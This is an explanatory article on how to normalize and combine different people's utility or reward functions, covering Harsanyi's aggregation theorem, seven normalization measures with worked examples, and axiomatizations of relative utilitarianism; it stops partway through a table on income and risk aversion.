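# Normalization schemes for combining individual utility or reward functions

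## Why can people's utilities not simply be added?

A normalization scheme is a rule for putting different people's preferences on a common numerical scale so that they can be added. The need for one arises in social choice theory, which studies how a group should turn its members' preferences into a single decision, and in utilitarian ethics, which ranks outcomes by the total of how good they are for each person. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, proposed working out an act's good and bad tendencies for each person it affects and then summing the numbers. Hilary Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, remarks that Bentham never justified summing in particular. Before summing can be justified, however, we need to know what the numbers represent and whether one person's numbers can be compared with another's.

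Decision theory explains precisely where utilities come from, but only for one person at a time, which is why different people's utilities cannot simply be added.

### How choices between gambles produce numbers

A utility function represents one person's preferences by assigning higher numbers to the options that person likes better. If the numbers only have to represent a ranking, then for someone who prefers coffee to tea and tea to water, 3, 2 and 1 will do, and so will 100, 0 and −8. Because the gaps between such numbers are arbitrary, their averages can't be used to compare risky options. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), an even chance of options numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, which is higher than the 2.5 from an even chance of options numbered 0 and 5. Changing the 5 to a 10 keeps the ranking of the four options the same, but the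 second gamble's average rises to 5, which is now higher than the first's.

Frank Ramsey in 1926, and then John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, saw that choices between gambles carry more information than choices between certainties. Offer the coffee drinker a choice between tea for certain and a gamble that gives coffee with some probability and water otherwise. At a high enough chance of coffee the gamble looks better than the tea, and at a low enough chance it looks worse. Suppose the two are equally attractive when the chance of coffee is 60%. Then tea lies 60% of the way from water to coffee. Give water the number 0 and coffee the number 1, and tea must get

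0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6.

This calculation, each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability and the results summed, gives the gamble's expected utility.

The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* shows that the same method works for options outside the original range. If our drinker is indifferent between coffee for certain and an even chance of hot chocolate or water, hot chocolate must have utility 2, since half of 2 is 1. If the drinker is indifferent between water for certain and a gamble with a 20% chance of coffee and an 80% chance of warm milk, milk must have utility −0.25, because 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−0.25) = 0. Once we have picked the first two numbers arbitrarily, the drinker's choices determine all the rest.

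None of this works unless the person's preferences hang together. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, the expected-utility axioms, come to four:

- Completeness: of any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: someone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
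- Independence: if A is at least as good as B, then a gamble that gives A with some probability and C otherwise is at least as good as the same gamble with B in place of A.

(Some presentations add a fifth condition, that only the final probabilities of the outcomes matter, however many stages the gamble has.) If a person's preferences satisfy these conditions, we can assign numbers to outcomes so that the person ranks all gambles by their expected utility.

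Real people do not always satisfy these axioms. The economist Maurice Allais produced the best-known counterexample in the early 1950s. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Removing the same 66% chance of $2,400 from both options leaves a 34% chance of $2,400 against a 33% chance of $2,500, and many of the same people then switch to the larger prize, which violates independence. Someone who chooses this way and cares only about the money has no utility function of the kind described here, so there is nothing to normalize. Normalization schemes all assume that this problem is absent or has already been resolved.

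### What the numbers leave open

The choice of 0 for water and 1 for coffee was free. Someone else could have started with 1 and 5, and tea would have come out at 3.4, which is again 60% of the way up. In general, if u is a utility function for a person's preferences, then so is

u′ = a·u + b, with a greater than zero.

A positive affine transformation multiplies a utility function u by a positive number a and adds any constant b. It cannot change the ranking of gambles, because the expected value of a·u + b is a times the expected value of u, plus b. Conversely, any two functions that represent the same person's preferences by expected utility differ only by such a transformation.

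The textbook compares utilities to temperatures, which behave in the same way. Ten degrees Celsius is 50 degrees Fahrenheit and 20 degrees Celsius is 68, so the second temperature is "twice as hot" only on the Celsius scale. Comparisons of differences are the same on both scales. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is half as big as a rise from 20 to 40, and this is still true when the temperatures are converted to Fahrenheit. For the coffee drinker, the ratio of the step from water to tea to the step from water to coffee is 0.6 under every permissible set of numbers. But "tea has 60% of the utility of coffee" is not a fact about the drinker, because the figure would be 68% on the second scale.

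A person's preferences fix the ratios of differences within their utility function, but not its zero point or unit.

The trouble comes from the open unit. A second person might rank the drinks the same way and also find tea exactly as good as a 60% chance of coffee. The two could then accept and refuse exactly the same gambles even if the first craves coffee and the second hardly cares what is in the cup, so their choices don't show that getting coffee instead of water matters equally to both. A gamble only compares a person's own stakes with each other. If everything matters ten times as much to somebody, that factor appears on both sides of every choice and cancels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two travellers who can have identical preferences over all the destinations and lotteries, even though the best destination is a dream come true for one and the best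 of a bad lot for the other.

An interpersonal comparison is a claim that one person's gain is larger than, smaller than or equal to another's. Utility functions built from people's preferences over gambles provide no basis for such claims. Greaves concludes that without a further standard of comparison, the sum of these utilities is "not even well-defined".

### Harsanyi's theorem

Given all this, one might give up on adding and look for some other way to combine preferences. The main argument against doing so comes from the economist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, stated what is now the aggregation theorem, and later authors supplied rigorous proofs. It has three conditions:

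1. Each individual's preferences over gambles satisfy the expected-utility axioms.
2. The group's ranking of gambles satisfies them too. The group, or whoever decides on its behalf, must be as consistent under risk as its members are.
3. The group respects unanimity. If every member is indifferent between two gambles, so is the group; if at least one member prefers the first and nobody prefers the second, the group prefers the first. Economists call this the strong Pareto condition.

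Pick any utility function u₁, u₂, … for each member, and any utility function U for the group. Then, in the version that Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, set out, there are positive weights w₁, w₂, … and a constant such that

U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ + constant.

Here is a rough argument for why these mild conditions force a sum. We can describe each gamble by a list of the members' expected utilities. If two gambles have the same list, every member is indifferent between them, so the group must be too. The group's expected utility therefore depends only on the list. Now suppose a fair coin toss decides between two gambles. Each member's expected utility for the coin toss is halfway between their expected utilities for the two gambles, and the same is true of the group, since it also obeys the axioms. Other probabilities give weighted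 averages in the same way. The only functions of the list that preserve all these averages are weighted sums plus a constant.

Marcus Pivato's *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem* shows how the signs of the weights depend on the unanimity condition. If the group only has to be indifferent whenever everyone is, some weights may be negative, so the group could count a member's loss as a gain. If the group must like one gamble at least as much as another whenever every member does, no weight can be negative, but some can be zero, so some members might not count at all. Only the strong unanimity condition makes every weight positive.

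Critics have objected especially to the second condition. Fleurbaey and Mongin cite the economist Peter Diamond, who questioned in 1967 whether a group's ranking should obey the expected-utility axioms. Suppose two children want one toy, and the group thinks it equally good whichever child gets it. The independence axiom then requires the group to consider tossing a coin for the toy no better than handing it to the first child. Many people think the coin toss is better because it is fairer. A defender of the axiom can reply that "getting the toy after a fair toss" and "getting the toy by decree" are different outcomes and should have different utilities. But if theorists may redescribe outcomes whenever the axiom has an unwelcome implication, the axiom rules out very little.

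The theorem also applies only to gambles whose probabilities everyone accepts. When people disagree about the probabilities, unanimity and expected utility can conflict. Peitler and Schlag (2024) describe this result of Mongin's as an impossibility in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*. Normalization schemes mostly don't address this problem. They assume a weighted sum and provide a way to choose the weights.

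The theorem does not determine the weights. A group can rank gambles by u₁ + u₂, by u₁ + 1,000u₂, or with any other positive weights, and still meet all three conditions. Peitler and Schlag state that Harsanyi did not identify the weights, and they add axioms to determine them. At most, a given group ranking determines the weights up to a common factor, and sometimes it does not do even that. If two members have the same utility function, weights of 1 and 3 give the same ranking as weights of 2 and 2. Pivato's statement of the theorem excludes such cases by requiring each member to care about something to which all the others are indifferent.

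### A scale is a set of weights

Ana and Ben are deciding whether to spend an afternoon at the park or the museum. Ana prefers the park and Ben prefers the museum. Someone writes down a utility function for each of them and adds the two functions together.

| Option | Ana | Ben | Sum | Ben, doubled | New sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park | 3 | 0 | **3** | 0 | 3 |
| Museum | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | **4** |

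With the first set of numbers, they go to the park. If Ben's numbers are doubled, they go to the museum, even though his preferences haven't changed. He still prefers the museum and ranks every gamble between the two places as before, so both columns describe him correctly. Adding a constant to both of Ben's numbers, unlike multiplying them, can't change the choice. Adding 10 to his original numbers makes the totals 13 and 12, so the park is still ahead by one. Reward functions in machine learning, which score a system's behaviour so that training can raise the score, present the same problem. Multiplying one of them by a positive number doesn't change which behaviour it ranks highest, but it does change how much that function affects a total.

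The museum also wins if Ben's numbers stay at 0 and 2 but each of his units counts twice. The arithmetic is the same, so doubling Ben's numbers is equivalent to giving him twice the weight. More generally, if the group ranks options by a weighted sum and someone rescales member i's utility function by a factor aᵢ, dividing that member's weight by aᵢ restores the original ranking. Greaves states the theorem's conclusion without explicit weights, as a plain sum of suitably chosen utility functions. Choosing those functions includes choosing their scales, which has the same effect as choosing weights.

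It follows that "everyone counts equally" does not yet tell Ana and Ben where to go. Equal weights on the first pair of columns send them to the park, and equal weights on the doubled column send them to the museum. The same applies to the "utility monster", a creature from philosophical thought experiments that gets so much more utility out of resources than anybody else that a utilitarian would have to hand it everything. One reply in the discussion under *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, an online essay about how an AI could combine everyone's preferences, is that one can multiply the monster's utility function by a small coefficient. So one can. But nothing in the monster's preferences, or in anyone else's, indicates how small the coefficient should be. (Whether these numbers measure well-being, so that facts about people might settle the matter, is a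 further question.)

A normalization, then, is a rule that picks one representative of each person's utility function so that the results can go into a sum. The schemes share a general form. They rank options by

u₁/N(u₁) + u₂/N(u₂) + … + uₙ/N(uₙ),

where N is some measure of the size of a utility function. It could be the distance from a person's worst option to the best, or how widely the numbers spread around their average, or the value to that person of a little extra money. Whatever N is, it has to grow in step with the numbers it measures and ignore added constants:

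N(a·u + b) = a·N(u), for every a greater than zero.

Dividing each person's utilities by N cancels the arbitrary multiplier. If N is the difference between a person's highest and lowest utilities, Ana's N is 3 and Ben's is 2. Dividing gives each of them a 1 for the preferred place and a 0 for the other, so the two places tie. Doubling Ben's numbers also doubles his N to 4, so the places still tie.

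The relative weight is how much one unit of a person's original utility counts against one unit of another's after normalization. Here each of Ana's units counts for 1/3 and each of Ben's for 1/2, so three of hers balance two of his. A different N could give different relative weights for the same preferences. The formula fails only for a person who is indifferent among all the options, whose N is zero on most of these measures. Peitler and Schlag give such a person a utility of 0 for every option. This doesn't affect how the options rank, because an indifferent person's utilities would have changed every option's total by the same amount.

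## Does the choice of scale change the decision?

With only two options, the choice of scale mostly makes no difference. In the choice between the park and the museum, one person's options were 3 apart and the other's were 2 apart. The ratio of the two sizes is 3 to 2 whether we measure size by the range, the standard deviation or the distance from the average to the best option, because each measure is a fixed fraction of the gap between the two options. With more options, two people can have the same range but differ in where the rest of their options fall. Different measures can then give different weights, which can change which option wins.

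### Seven measures of size

In the table, u(x) is a person's utility for option x, ū is the unweighted average of that person's utilities over all options, and d is the default, the outcome if the group decides nothing.

| Scheme | N(u) | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| Range | max u − min u | The gap between the person's worst and best options |
| Standard deviation (variance normalization) | √ of the average of (u(x) − ū)² | How far options typically lie from the person's average, with distant options counting extra |
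| Best minus mean | max u − ū | The gain from having one's favourite instead of a random option |
| Mean minus worst | ū − min u | The gain from having a random option instead of the worst |
| Mean absolute difference | average of ∣u(x) − u(y)∣ over all pairs | The gain from having the better of two random options instead of the worse |
| Mean absolute deviation from the median | average of ∣u(x) − median of u∣ | The average distance from the middle of the person's ranking |
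| Best minus default (stakes normalization) | max u − u(d) | The gain from having one's favourite instead of what happens anyway |

*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* defines all of these except best minus default. The article is mostly about how to act when unsure which moral theory is right. That problem has the same mathematics because a theory's scores for different acts also have no natural unit. The economist Amartya Sen suggested a version of mean minus worst in 1970, and the philosopher Andrew Sepielli suggested best minus mean in 2013, both to argue that there is no special reason to prefer the range.

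Variance normalization divides each person's numbers by their standard deviation, not their variance, because N must grow in proportion to the numbers. Doubling the numbers doubles the standard deviation but quadruples the variance, which is the standard deviation squared. The name still fits because people with equal standard deviations also have equal variances.

Sen's version sets each person's worst option to 0 and makes the utilities of all the options add up to 1. Once the worst option is at 0, the total before rescaling is the number of options times the difference between the mean and the worst. Everyone faces the same number of options, so dividing by this total gives the same relative weights as dividing by mean minus worst. Aziz (2019), in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*, describes a similar "unit-sum" convention as standard in computational social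 choice, the branch of computer science that studies voting and the division of goods. Each person's utilities still add up to 1, but the worst option need not be at 0. When it isn't, the weights can differ from those given by mean minus worst.

The online essay *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* interprets most of the measures as the amount of utility a person would give up to move from one situation to a better one. The range is the amount they would give up to make every decision themselves instead of having an enemy make them all. Best minus mean is the amount they would give up to replace random decisions with their own, and best minus default is the amount they would give up to replace the default with their own decisions. The standard deviation doesn't fit this pattern because it depends on squares. Another short essay, *intertheoretic utility comparison examples*, also interprets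 best minus mean as the amount of utility that people who did not know their own preferences would give up to learn them, since they could otherwise only choose at random.

Dividing by best minus default also fails for anyone whose favourite option is the default, because the divisor is zero. This happens even if the person cares a great deal about which other option might replace the default.

### Ann, Ben and six options

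A new pair, Ann and another Ben, must choose one of six options. These are the only options that could ever arise, so there is no doubt about which ones to measure over. The default is S.

| Option | Ann | Ben | Total when Ben's relative weight is w |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 4 | 10 + 4w |
| Q | 9 | 6 | 9 + 6w |
| R | 4 | 10 | 4 + 10w |
| S (default) | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| T | 0 | 4 | 4w |
| U | 0 | 5 | 5w |

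A normalized sum is Ann's utility divided by her N, plus Ben's divided by his. Multiplying the whole sum by Ann's N changes no ranking and leaves

Ann's utility + w × Ben's utility, where w = N(Ann) / N(Ben).

So a scheme affects the decision here only through the ratio of the two sizes. The larger Ann's N is compared with Ben's, the more Ben's units count.

We can work out which option wins at each weight before looking at any scheme. P beats Q when 10 + 4w is more than 9 + 6w, which happens when w is below 0.5. Q beats R when 9 + 6w is more than 4 + 10w, which happens when w is below 1.25. The other three options never win. P is better than S for both people, Q is better than U for both, and P is better than T for Ann and just as good for Ben. That leaves three possibilities:

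- P wins if w is below 0.5.
- Q wins if w is between 0.5 and 1.25.
- R wins if w is above 1.25.

S, T and U still affect the sizes, even though no positive weight could make them win. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) notes that range normalization is sensitive to adding or deleting options that are worse for everyone.

The standard deviation takes the most arithmetic. Ann's six utilities add up to 31, so her average is 5.17. The squared distances from that average add up to 100.83. Dividing by six gives a variance of 16.81, and the square root is 4.10. Ben's utilities add up to 29, his average is 4.83, and the same steps give a variance of 8.81 and a standard deviation of 2.97. His relative weight is therefore 4.10 / 2.97 = 1.38, and R wins. These are the results for all seven schemes, in order of Ben's weight:

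| Scheme | Ann's N | Ben's N | Ben's relative weight | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best minus default | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | **P** |
| Best minus mean | 4.83 | 5.17 | 0.94 | **Q** |
| Range | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | **Q** |
| Mean minus worst | 5.17 | 4.83 | 1.07 | **Q** |
| Standard deviation | 4.10 | 2.97 | 1.38 | **R** |
| Mean absolute difference | 5.40 | 3.80 | 1.42 | **R** |
| Mean absolute deviation from the median | 3.83 | 2.17 | 1.77 | **R** |

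The choice of scale can change the decision. Neither Ann's nor Ben's preferences change from row to row, yet each of the three options that could win does win under some scheme. Ben's weight is almost nine times as large under the deviation from the median as under best minus default.

None of this depends on the units of the utilities, because dividing by N cancels them in every row. The unit-sum convention also removes the effect of multiplying someone's utilities by a constant, but not of adding one. Here it agrees with mean minus worst, because both people's worst options are already at 0. Ann's total is 31 and Ben's is 29, so his weight is 31/29, or 1.07. Adding 10 to each of Ben's utilities doesn't change his preferences, but it raises his total to 89 and lowers his weight to 0.35, so P wins instead of Q. Setting everyone's worst option to 0 first avoids this problem.

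### Why the schemes disagree

Best minus default gives Ann her favourite because she already does well under the default, S. It is worth 8 to her out of a possible 10, so she can gain only 2 units, while Ben is at 0 and could gain 10. The scheme scales these two gains to the same size, so each of Ann's units counts as much as five of Ben's. *Gains from trade*, an online essay, proposes a bargaining rule of this kind, in which the default scores 0 and full control over the other party's decisions scores 1. It explains that scaling a small potential gain up to 1 multiplies the person's whole utility function by a large number.

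Other versions of stakes normalization limit which outcomes can count as the best. Peitler's *Rational Bargaining* (2023) sets the disagreement point to 0 and the best alternative to 1, but allows only alternatives that leave nobody worse off than disagreement would. This excludes R, which drops Ann from 8 to 4. Ben's best remaining option is Q, worth 6 to him, so his weight rises to 2/6, or 0.33. Pivato's *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution* (2007) has a similar restriction but also counts gambles. An 80% chance of Q with a 20% chance of R leaves Ann at exactly 8 and gives Ben 6.8, which makes his weight 0.29. Ben's weight is below 0.5 under all three versions, so P wins under each.

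The range gives Ann and Ben equal weight because their best and worst options are equally far apart, and it ignores the options in between. Best minus mean and mean minus worst reflect the other options only through the average. Ann's average is slightly higher than Ben's, so her best option is slightly closer to her average than his is to his, and her worst is slightly further away. Ben's weight is therefore slightly under 1 with best minus mean and slightly over 1 with mean minus worst, and Q wins with both.

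The last three measures favour Ben because Ann's utilities are more spread out. Three of her options are worth 8 or more and two are worth nothing, with only R in between. Ben has one excellent option, one terrible one and four that he values between 4 and 6. A typical difference between two options is therefore larger on Ann's scale, so a scheme that equalizes typical differences scales her utilities down relative to his.

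How much it shrinks them depends on how heavily it counts the extremes. Ben's best and worst options supply about 95% of his variance, because squaring makes large distances count for much more than small ones. The deviation from the median doesn't square distances, so the same two options supply only 77% of the total. Ben's four middling options then pull his N down more, and his weight rises from 1.38 to 1.77.

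If Ann and Ben know all this in advance, choosing a scheme is no easier than choosing an option. Ann will want best minus default, and Ben will want one of the three measures of spread. *Gains from trade* acknowledges that people who know exactly what is on offer will each prefer the system that gives them more. A scheme can settle their disagreement only if they have a reason to accept it other than the option it selects. Its supporters might appeal to equal influence, or to what each person would have without an agreement.

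### When the schemes must agree

All the schemes choose the same option when it is everybody's favourite. Everyone gives that option their highest score, so it has the highest total under any positive weights. Peitler and Schlag require this through the strong Pareto condition, and their range rule satisfies it whether the range is measured over the options now available or over all the options that could arise.

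The schemes also lead to the same decision when one option wins across the whole range of weights they produce. Suppose Ben valued Q at 9.5 instead of 6. Q would then beat P whenever his weight was above 0.18, and it would beat R whenever his weight was below 10. The change also alters some of the weights, which now run from 0.20 for best minus default to 1.39 for the deviation from the median. Q therefore wins under all seven schemes, even though it is nobody's favourite and the schemes still give Ben's units very different weights.

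Before arguing about which scheme is right, a group can find the weights at which the winner changes and check whether the schemes it takes seriously fall on different sides. In the original case, the winner changes when Ben's weight is 1.25. Range and variance normalization fall on opposite sides of that value, so anyone choosing between them has to decide whether Ben's weight should be 1 or 1.38. Someone choosing between range and mean minus worst does not have to decide, because Q wins under both.

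An option can look like a fair compromise and still lose under every scheme. If we add an option V that Ann and Ben both value at 7, it beats Q only if Ben's weight is above 2 and beats R only if his weight is below 1, so no weight makes it the winner. This is because a gamble with a 60% chance of Q and a 40% chance of R gives Ann the same expected utility as V, 7, and gives Ben more, 7.6. Someone who still prefers V, perhaps because it guarantees both people the same number, objects to ranking options by a weighted sum, and changing the scale doesn't resolve that objection.

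## Why scale everyone from zero to one?

Relative utilitarianism ranks options by the sum of range-normalized utilities, with each person's worst option at 0 and their best at 1. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2021) observe in *Fair Utilitarianism* that von Neumann and Morgenstern's method already produces numbers from 0 to 1, as it did for the coffee drinker. Relative utilitarianism adds the claim that the distance from 0 to 1 counts the same for every person.

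Nobody is quite sure who first proposed this. The economist Kenneth Arrow discussed the idea in 1951 and attributed it to the philosopher Abraham Kaplan, apparently from a conversation. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa discussed it in their 1957 textbook on game theory without naming a source. All three were critics of the idea. Others trace it to John Isbell in 1959 and Frederic Schick in 1971. *Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) gave the rule its present name and an axiomatization, a proof that it is the only rule that meets certain conditions. Several more axiomatizations have followed. Each is only as persuasive as its conditions, so we need to find the condition in each that brings in the zero-one scale.

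### Preferences of equal strength

Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and relative utilitarianism*, add a single condition to a version of Harsanyi's theorem. Like Pivato's, that version requires each person to care about something to which everyone else is indifferent. It gives no reason for the weights to be equal on any particular scale.

The extra condition is an impartiality axiom. Suppose two people disagree about two gambles, p and q, and everyone else is indifferent. If one person's preference for p is as strong as the other's preference for q, the group must be indifferent too. Any objection to this is likely to be about what "as strong as" means.

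Karni and Weymark define it through each person's best and worst options. For any gamble p, there is some chance of getting your best option, and otherwise your worst, that you find exactly as good as p. Call that chance Φ(p). Your strength of preference for p over q is then

Φ(p) − Φ(q).

If p is as good to you as a 70% chance of your best option, and q is as good as a 50% chance, your strength of preference for p over q is 0.2. We can think of this as your willingness to give up 20 percentage points of your chance of the best option to have p instead of q.

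The rest of the proof is short. Let Marta and Joe be any two members of the group. Only Marta cares what colour her office is, and the better colour is worth 0.3 to her on this measure. Only Joe cares which chair he gets, and the better chair is worth 0.2 to him. First we shrink Marta's stake to match Joe's by offering her a two-thirds chance of the better colour, which is worth 0.2. Then we let a coin toss decide whose office to change:

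- In gamble p, heads gives Marta her two-thirds chance of the better colour, and tails gives Joe the worse chair.
- In gamble q, heads gives Marta the worse colour, and tails gives Joe the better chair.

The coin halves both stakes, so Marta prefers p by 0.1, Joe prefers q by 0.1, and everyone else is indifferent. Impartiality makes the group indifferent too, so Marta's weight times 0.1 must equal Joe's weight times 0.1, which means their weights are equal. The same construction works for every pair of people, so the group ranks gambles by the unweighted sum of everyone's Φ. Since Φ is 0 for a person's worst option and 1 for their best, it is that person's range-normalized utility.

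The zero-one scale comes from the definition of strength of preference. If we instead defined strength as the difference in a person's utilities divided by the standard deviation of that person's utilities, the same impartiality axiom and the same proof would lead to variance normalization. Any other measure of size from the previous section would also work, as long as it isn't zero for anyone. The theorem shows that everyone gets equal weight once a scale is chosen, but it doesn't determine which scale to choose.

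Karni and Weymark are open about this. They call their measure a normative judgement and accept that it treats people as if they all had the same capacity for well-being, even if they don't. Here they follow the economist Lionel Robbins, who wrote in 1938 that this assumption rests on "ethical principle rather than scientific demonstration". They also offer three arguments for the measure, all of which they describe as contentious:

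- A difference in probability is a natural way to measure how much someone prefers one thing to another.
- Calculation is easy, because the utilities of certain outcomes determine the utilities of all gambles.
- If two people's opposed preferences between p and q are equally strong, they stay equally strong when we replace p and q by two different mixtures of them.

The points about calculation and mixtures are reasons not to measure strength by, say, the square root of Φ(p) − Φ(q). But utilities divided by their standard deviation have both properties too, so these points don't favor zero-to-one scaling over that method. The point about probability comes closer to justifying it, but doesn't explain why everyone's probabilities should refer to their own best and worst options. Karni's earlier axiomatization, from 1998, needs a similar assumption that any given chance of one's best option,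 with the worst otherwise, leaves everyone equally well off.

The theorem settles a technical dispute. Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont had argued in 1998 that nobody could derive equal weights without comparing how a rule treats different possible sets of preferences. Karni and Weymark derive them from one set, but they have to take strengths of preference as an input. They add that they have not claimed to give a compelling argument for making collective decisions this way.

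### Opinions that should make no difference

Dhillon and Mertens start from axioms about how the group's ranking should respond when its members' preferences change, rather than from a measure of preference strength. They get these axioms by weakening the conditions of Arrow's impossibility theorem. Arrow proved that any method of turning individual rankings into a group ranking must make one person a dictator if it meets a few mild-looking conditions. One of those conditions, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, is that the group's ranking of two options may depend only on how each member ranks those two. Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, cite a proof by Sen that the impossibility remains when rankings are replaced by preferences over gambles.

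*Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl 2020) gives an example of what is wrong with Arrow's condition. Two people have opposite favourites, f and g, and both give a third option, h, the same value α between 0 and 1.

| | f | g | h |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 1 | 0 | α |
| Second person | 0 | 1 | α |

If α is 0.99, h is almost as good as each person's favorite option, and if α is 0.01, it is almost as bad as their least favorite. Yet each person ranks every pair of options the same way in both cases, so Arrow's condition requires the group to rank h the same way too. Dhillon and Mertens open their paper with a quotation that makes the general point that to know whether one person prefers x to y more strongly than another prefers y to x, we have to look at how both of them compare x and y with other options.

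Their replacement lets other options affect the group's ranking unless those options are redundant. An option is redundant if there is one gamble over the remaining options that everyone finds exactly as good. The group's ranking of the remaining options must not depend on what anyone thinks of the redundant one.

This condition is stronger than it looks. Suppose Nora and Tom have money for one purchase. Nora would like a piano, has no use for drums or a ping-pong table, and values a guitar somewhere in between. Tom wants the ping-pong table and doesn't care about instruments.

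| | Piano | Guitar | Drums | Ping-pong table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 1 | 0.1 or 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Tom | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The guitar is redundant whether Nora values it at 0.1 or 0.9, because she finds it as good as a gamble between the piano and the drums, and Tom finds all three equally useless. Under range normalization, the piano and the ping-pong table tie in both cases. Under variance normalization, if Nora values the guitar at 0.1, one unit of her utility counts for 1.03 of Tom's, and the piano wins. If she values it at 0.9, her utilities are more spread out, so one unit counts for only 0.91 of Tom's, and the ping-pong table wins. Dhillon and Mertens's condition doesn't allow the value of a redundant option to decide between two others. For the same reason, it excludes the other measures that average over all the options.

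Zero-to-one scaling isn't the only rule that satisfies redundancy. Brandl describes another, adapted from Dhillon and Mertens, which finds the point maximizing the product of everyone's zero-one utilities and uses that point to set the weights. Under this rule, each person's weight depends on what the others want. Further conditions are needed to exclude such rules. Dhillon and Mertens require the group's preferences to respond positively to its members' preferences, to change continuously with them and to treat all members alike.

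Börgers and Choo reach the same result by a simpler route. They imagine observing a planner who chooses for the group and ask at what rate the planner trades one person's chance of their favourite outcome against another's. Any increase in a person's chance of their favourite outcome comes with an equal decrease in their chance of their least favourite. If the planner is indifferent when Marta gains one percentage point and Joe loses two, Marta's weight is twice Joe's. Under relative utilitarianism the rate is always one for one. Börgers and Choo derive this rate from three axioms, assuming that the planner respects unanimity.

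Separability requires the rate between Marta and Joe to depend only on Marta's and Joe's preferences, so the planner can't protect minorities by giving extra weight to people with unusual tastes. Each person's weight can then depend only on their own preferences, but the planner might still give less weight to people with bad taste. Invariance, a version of the redundancy condition, prevents this by requiring the rate to stay the same when someone changes their mind about an option like Nora's guitar. A series of such changes, one option at a time, can turn any preferences the theorem considers into any others, so a person's weight can't depend on what they prefer. Anonymity, which requires the planner to treat people alike whatever their names, then makes all the weights equal.

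The proof requires at least three people and more than six times as many options as people, and it excludes some sets of preferences, including any in which two people have identical preferences. Börgers and Choo present their axioms as a possible description of what planners do and don't ask whether planners ought to do it, so anyone who uses the theorem as a justification has to defend the axioms independently.

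One axiomatization in this family may not hold. Dhillon (1995), in *Extended Paretian Rules and Relative Utilitarianism*, replaced the continuity condition because it has no clear ethical meaning. The new condition is unanimity for groups: if we split society into two parts and both favour p over q, society must favour p. Börgers and Choo later found a counterexample to one of the results on which the published version (1998) relies. They don't know whether the main theorem can be repaired, and Karni and Weymark still list the question as open. The counterexample doesn't affect Dhillon and Mertens's theorem or Börgers and Choo's own.

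None of these theorems gives a special role to a default, the outcome that follows if the parties fail to agree. Dhillon notes that the setup resembles a bargaining problem without such an outcome. Supporters of stakes normalization can therefore reject the redundancy condition when it applies to the default, since they hold that the default is always relevant.

### Symmetry, and the price of a dollar

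Treating people symmetrically is not enough to justify zero-one scaling, because, as Sen objected, other scales are just as symmetric. Dhillon suggests that if any one axiom explains how the numbers become comparable between people, it must be anonymity, which rules out using different scales for different people. But Sen's own scale, which sets everyone's worst option at 0 and makes each person's utilities add up to 1, also applies one formula to everybody, so if Nora and Tom swapped preferences, they would swap weights as well. Dividing by the standard deviation is symmetric in the same sense.

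The redundancy condition can be used to answer Sen, but Karni and Weymark's theorem cannot, because its definition of strength already fixes the scale. On Sen's scale, the piano is worth 0.91 to Nora if she values the guitar at 0.1 but only 0.53 if she values it at 0.9, while the ping-pong table is worth 1 to Tom in both cases. So Sen's scale also makes the weight of Nora's wish for a piano depend on her opinion of the guitar. Whether that is a fault depends on whether we think this opinion is evidence about her stake in the decision. Someone who would be happy with most of the options has, in one sense, less to lose. Range normalization ignores this, and a new option can still change a person's scale by becoming their best or worst.

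Luce and Raiffa raise a more basic objection. A rich person and a poor person each gamble over one dollar, with nothing else at stake. Range normalization assigns 1 to winning the dollar and 0 to losing it for both of them. If only one of them can win, the two possible outcomes count as equally good, even if the poor person needs the dollar for dinner and the rich person wouldn't notice it. The philosopher Daniel Hausman later used the zero-one rule to argue against defining well-being as preference satisfaction.

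According to Fleurbaey and Zuber, Isbell and the economist Uzi Segal replied that the rule is one of fairness. Society treats everyone's best outcome as equivalent and everyone's worst outcome as equivalent, however they feel to each person, so the dollar need not feel the same to both gamblers. Segal (2000), in *Let's agree that all dictatorships are equally bad*, bases an axiomatization on a judgement of this kind. Society has a stock of goods to divide, and giving all of it to one person is equally bad whoever that person is. Suppose that getting nothing is worth 0 to everyone, and that getting everything is worth 40 to one person and 10 to another, in their own arbitrary units. The two dictatorships are equally bad only if 40 times the first person's weight equals 10 times the second's. Each person's weight must therefore be inversely proportional to the most utility that person could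 get.

The reply is valid, because a fairness rule can't be a false measurement, but there are other ideas about what is fair. Three friends choosing a holiday might want each person to have the same influence, regardless of who would enjoy their favourite place most. A charity with one dose of painkiller for two patients would want to consider which of them is in agony. The zero-one rule is far more attractive in the first case, where the aim is to give everyone an equal say.

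Fleurbaey and Zuber raise a different problem that appears when the rule is used to divide money. Suppose three people can each have an income from nothing to $100,000 and differ only in risk aversion, meaning how strongly they prefer a certain income to a gamble with the same average. In the table, x is income as a share of $100,000.

| Person | Utility | Certain income as good as an even chance of $100,000 or nothing | Value of an extra dollar at $20,000 (Jill's = 1) |
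|---|---|---|---|
| Jill | x | $50,000 | 1 |
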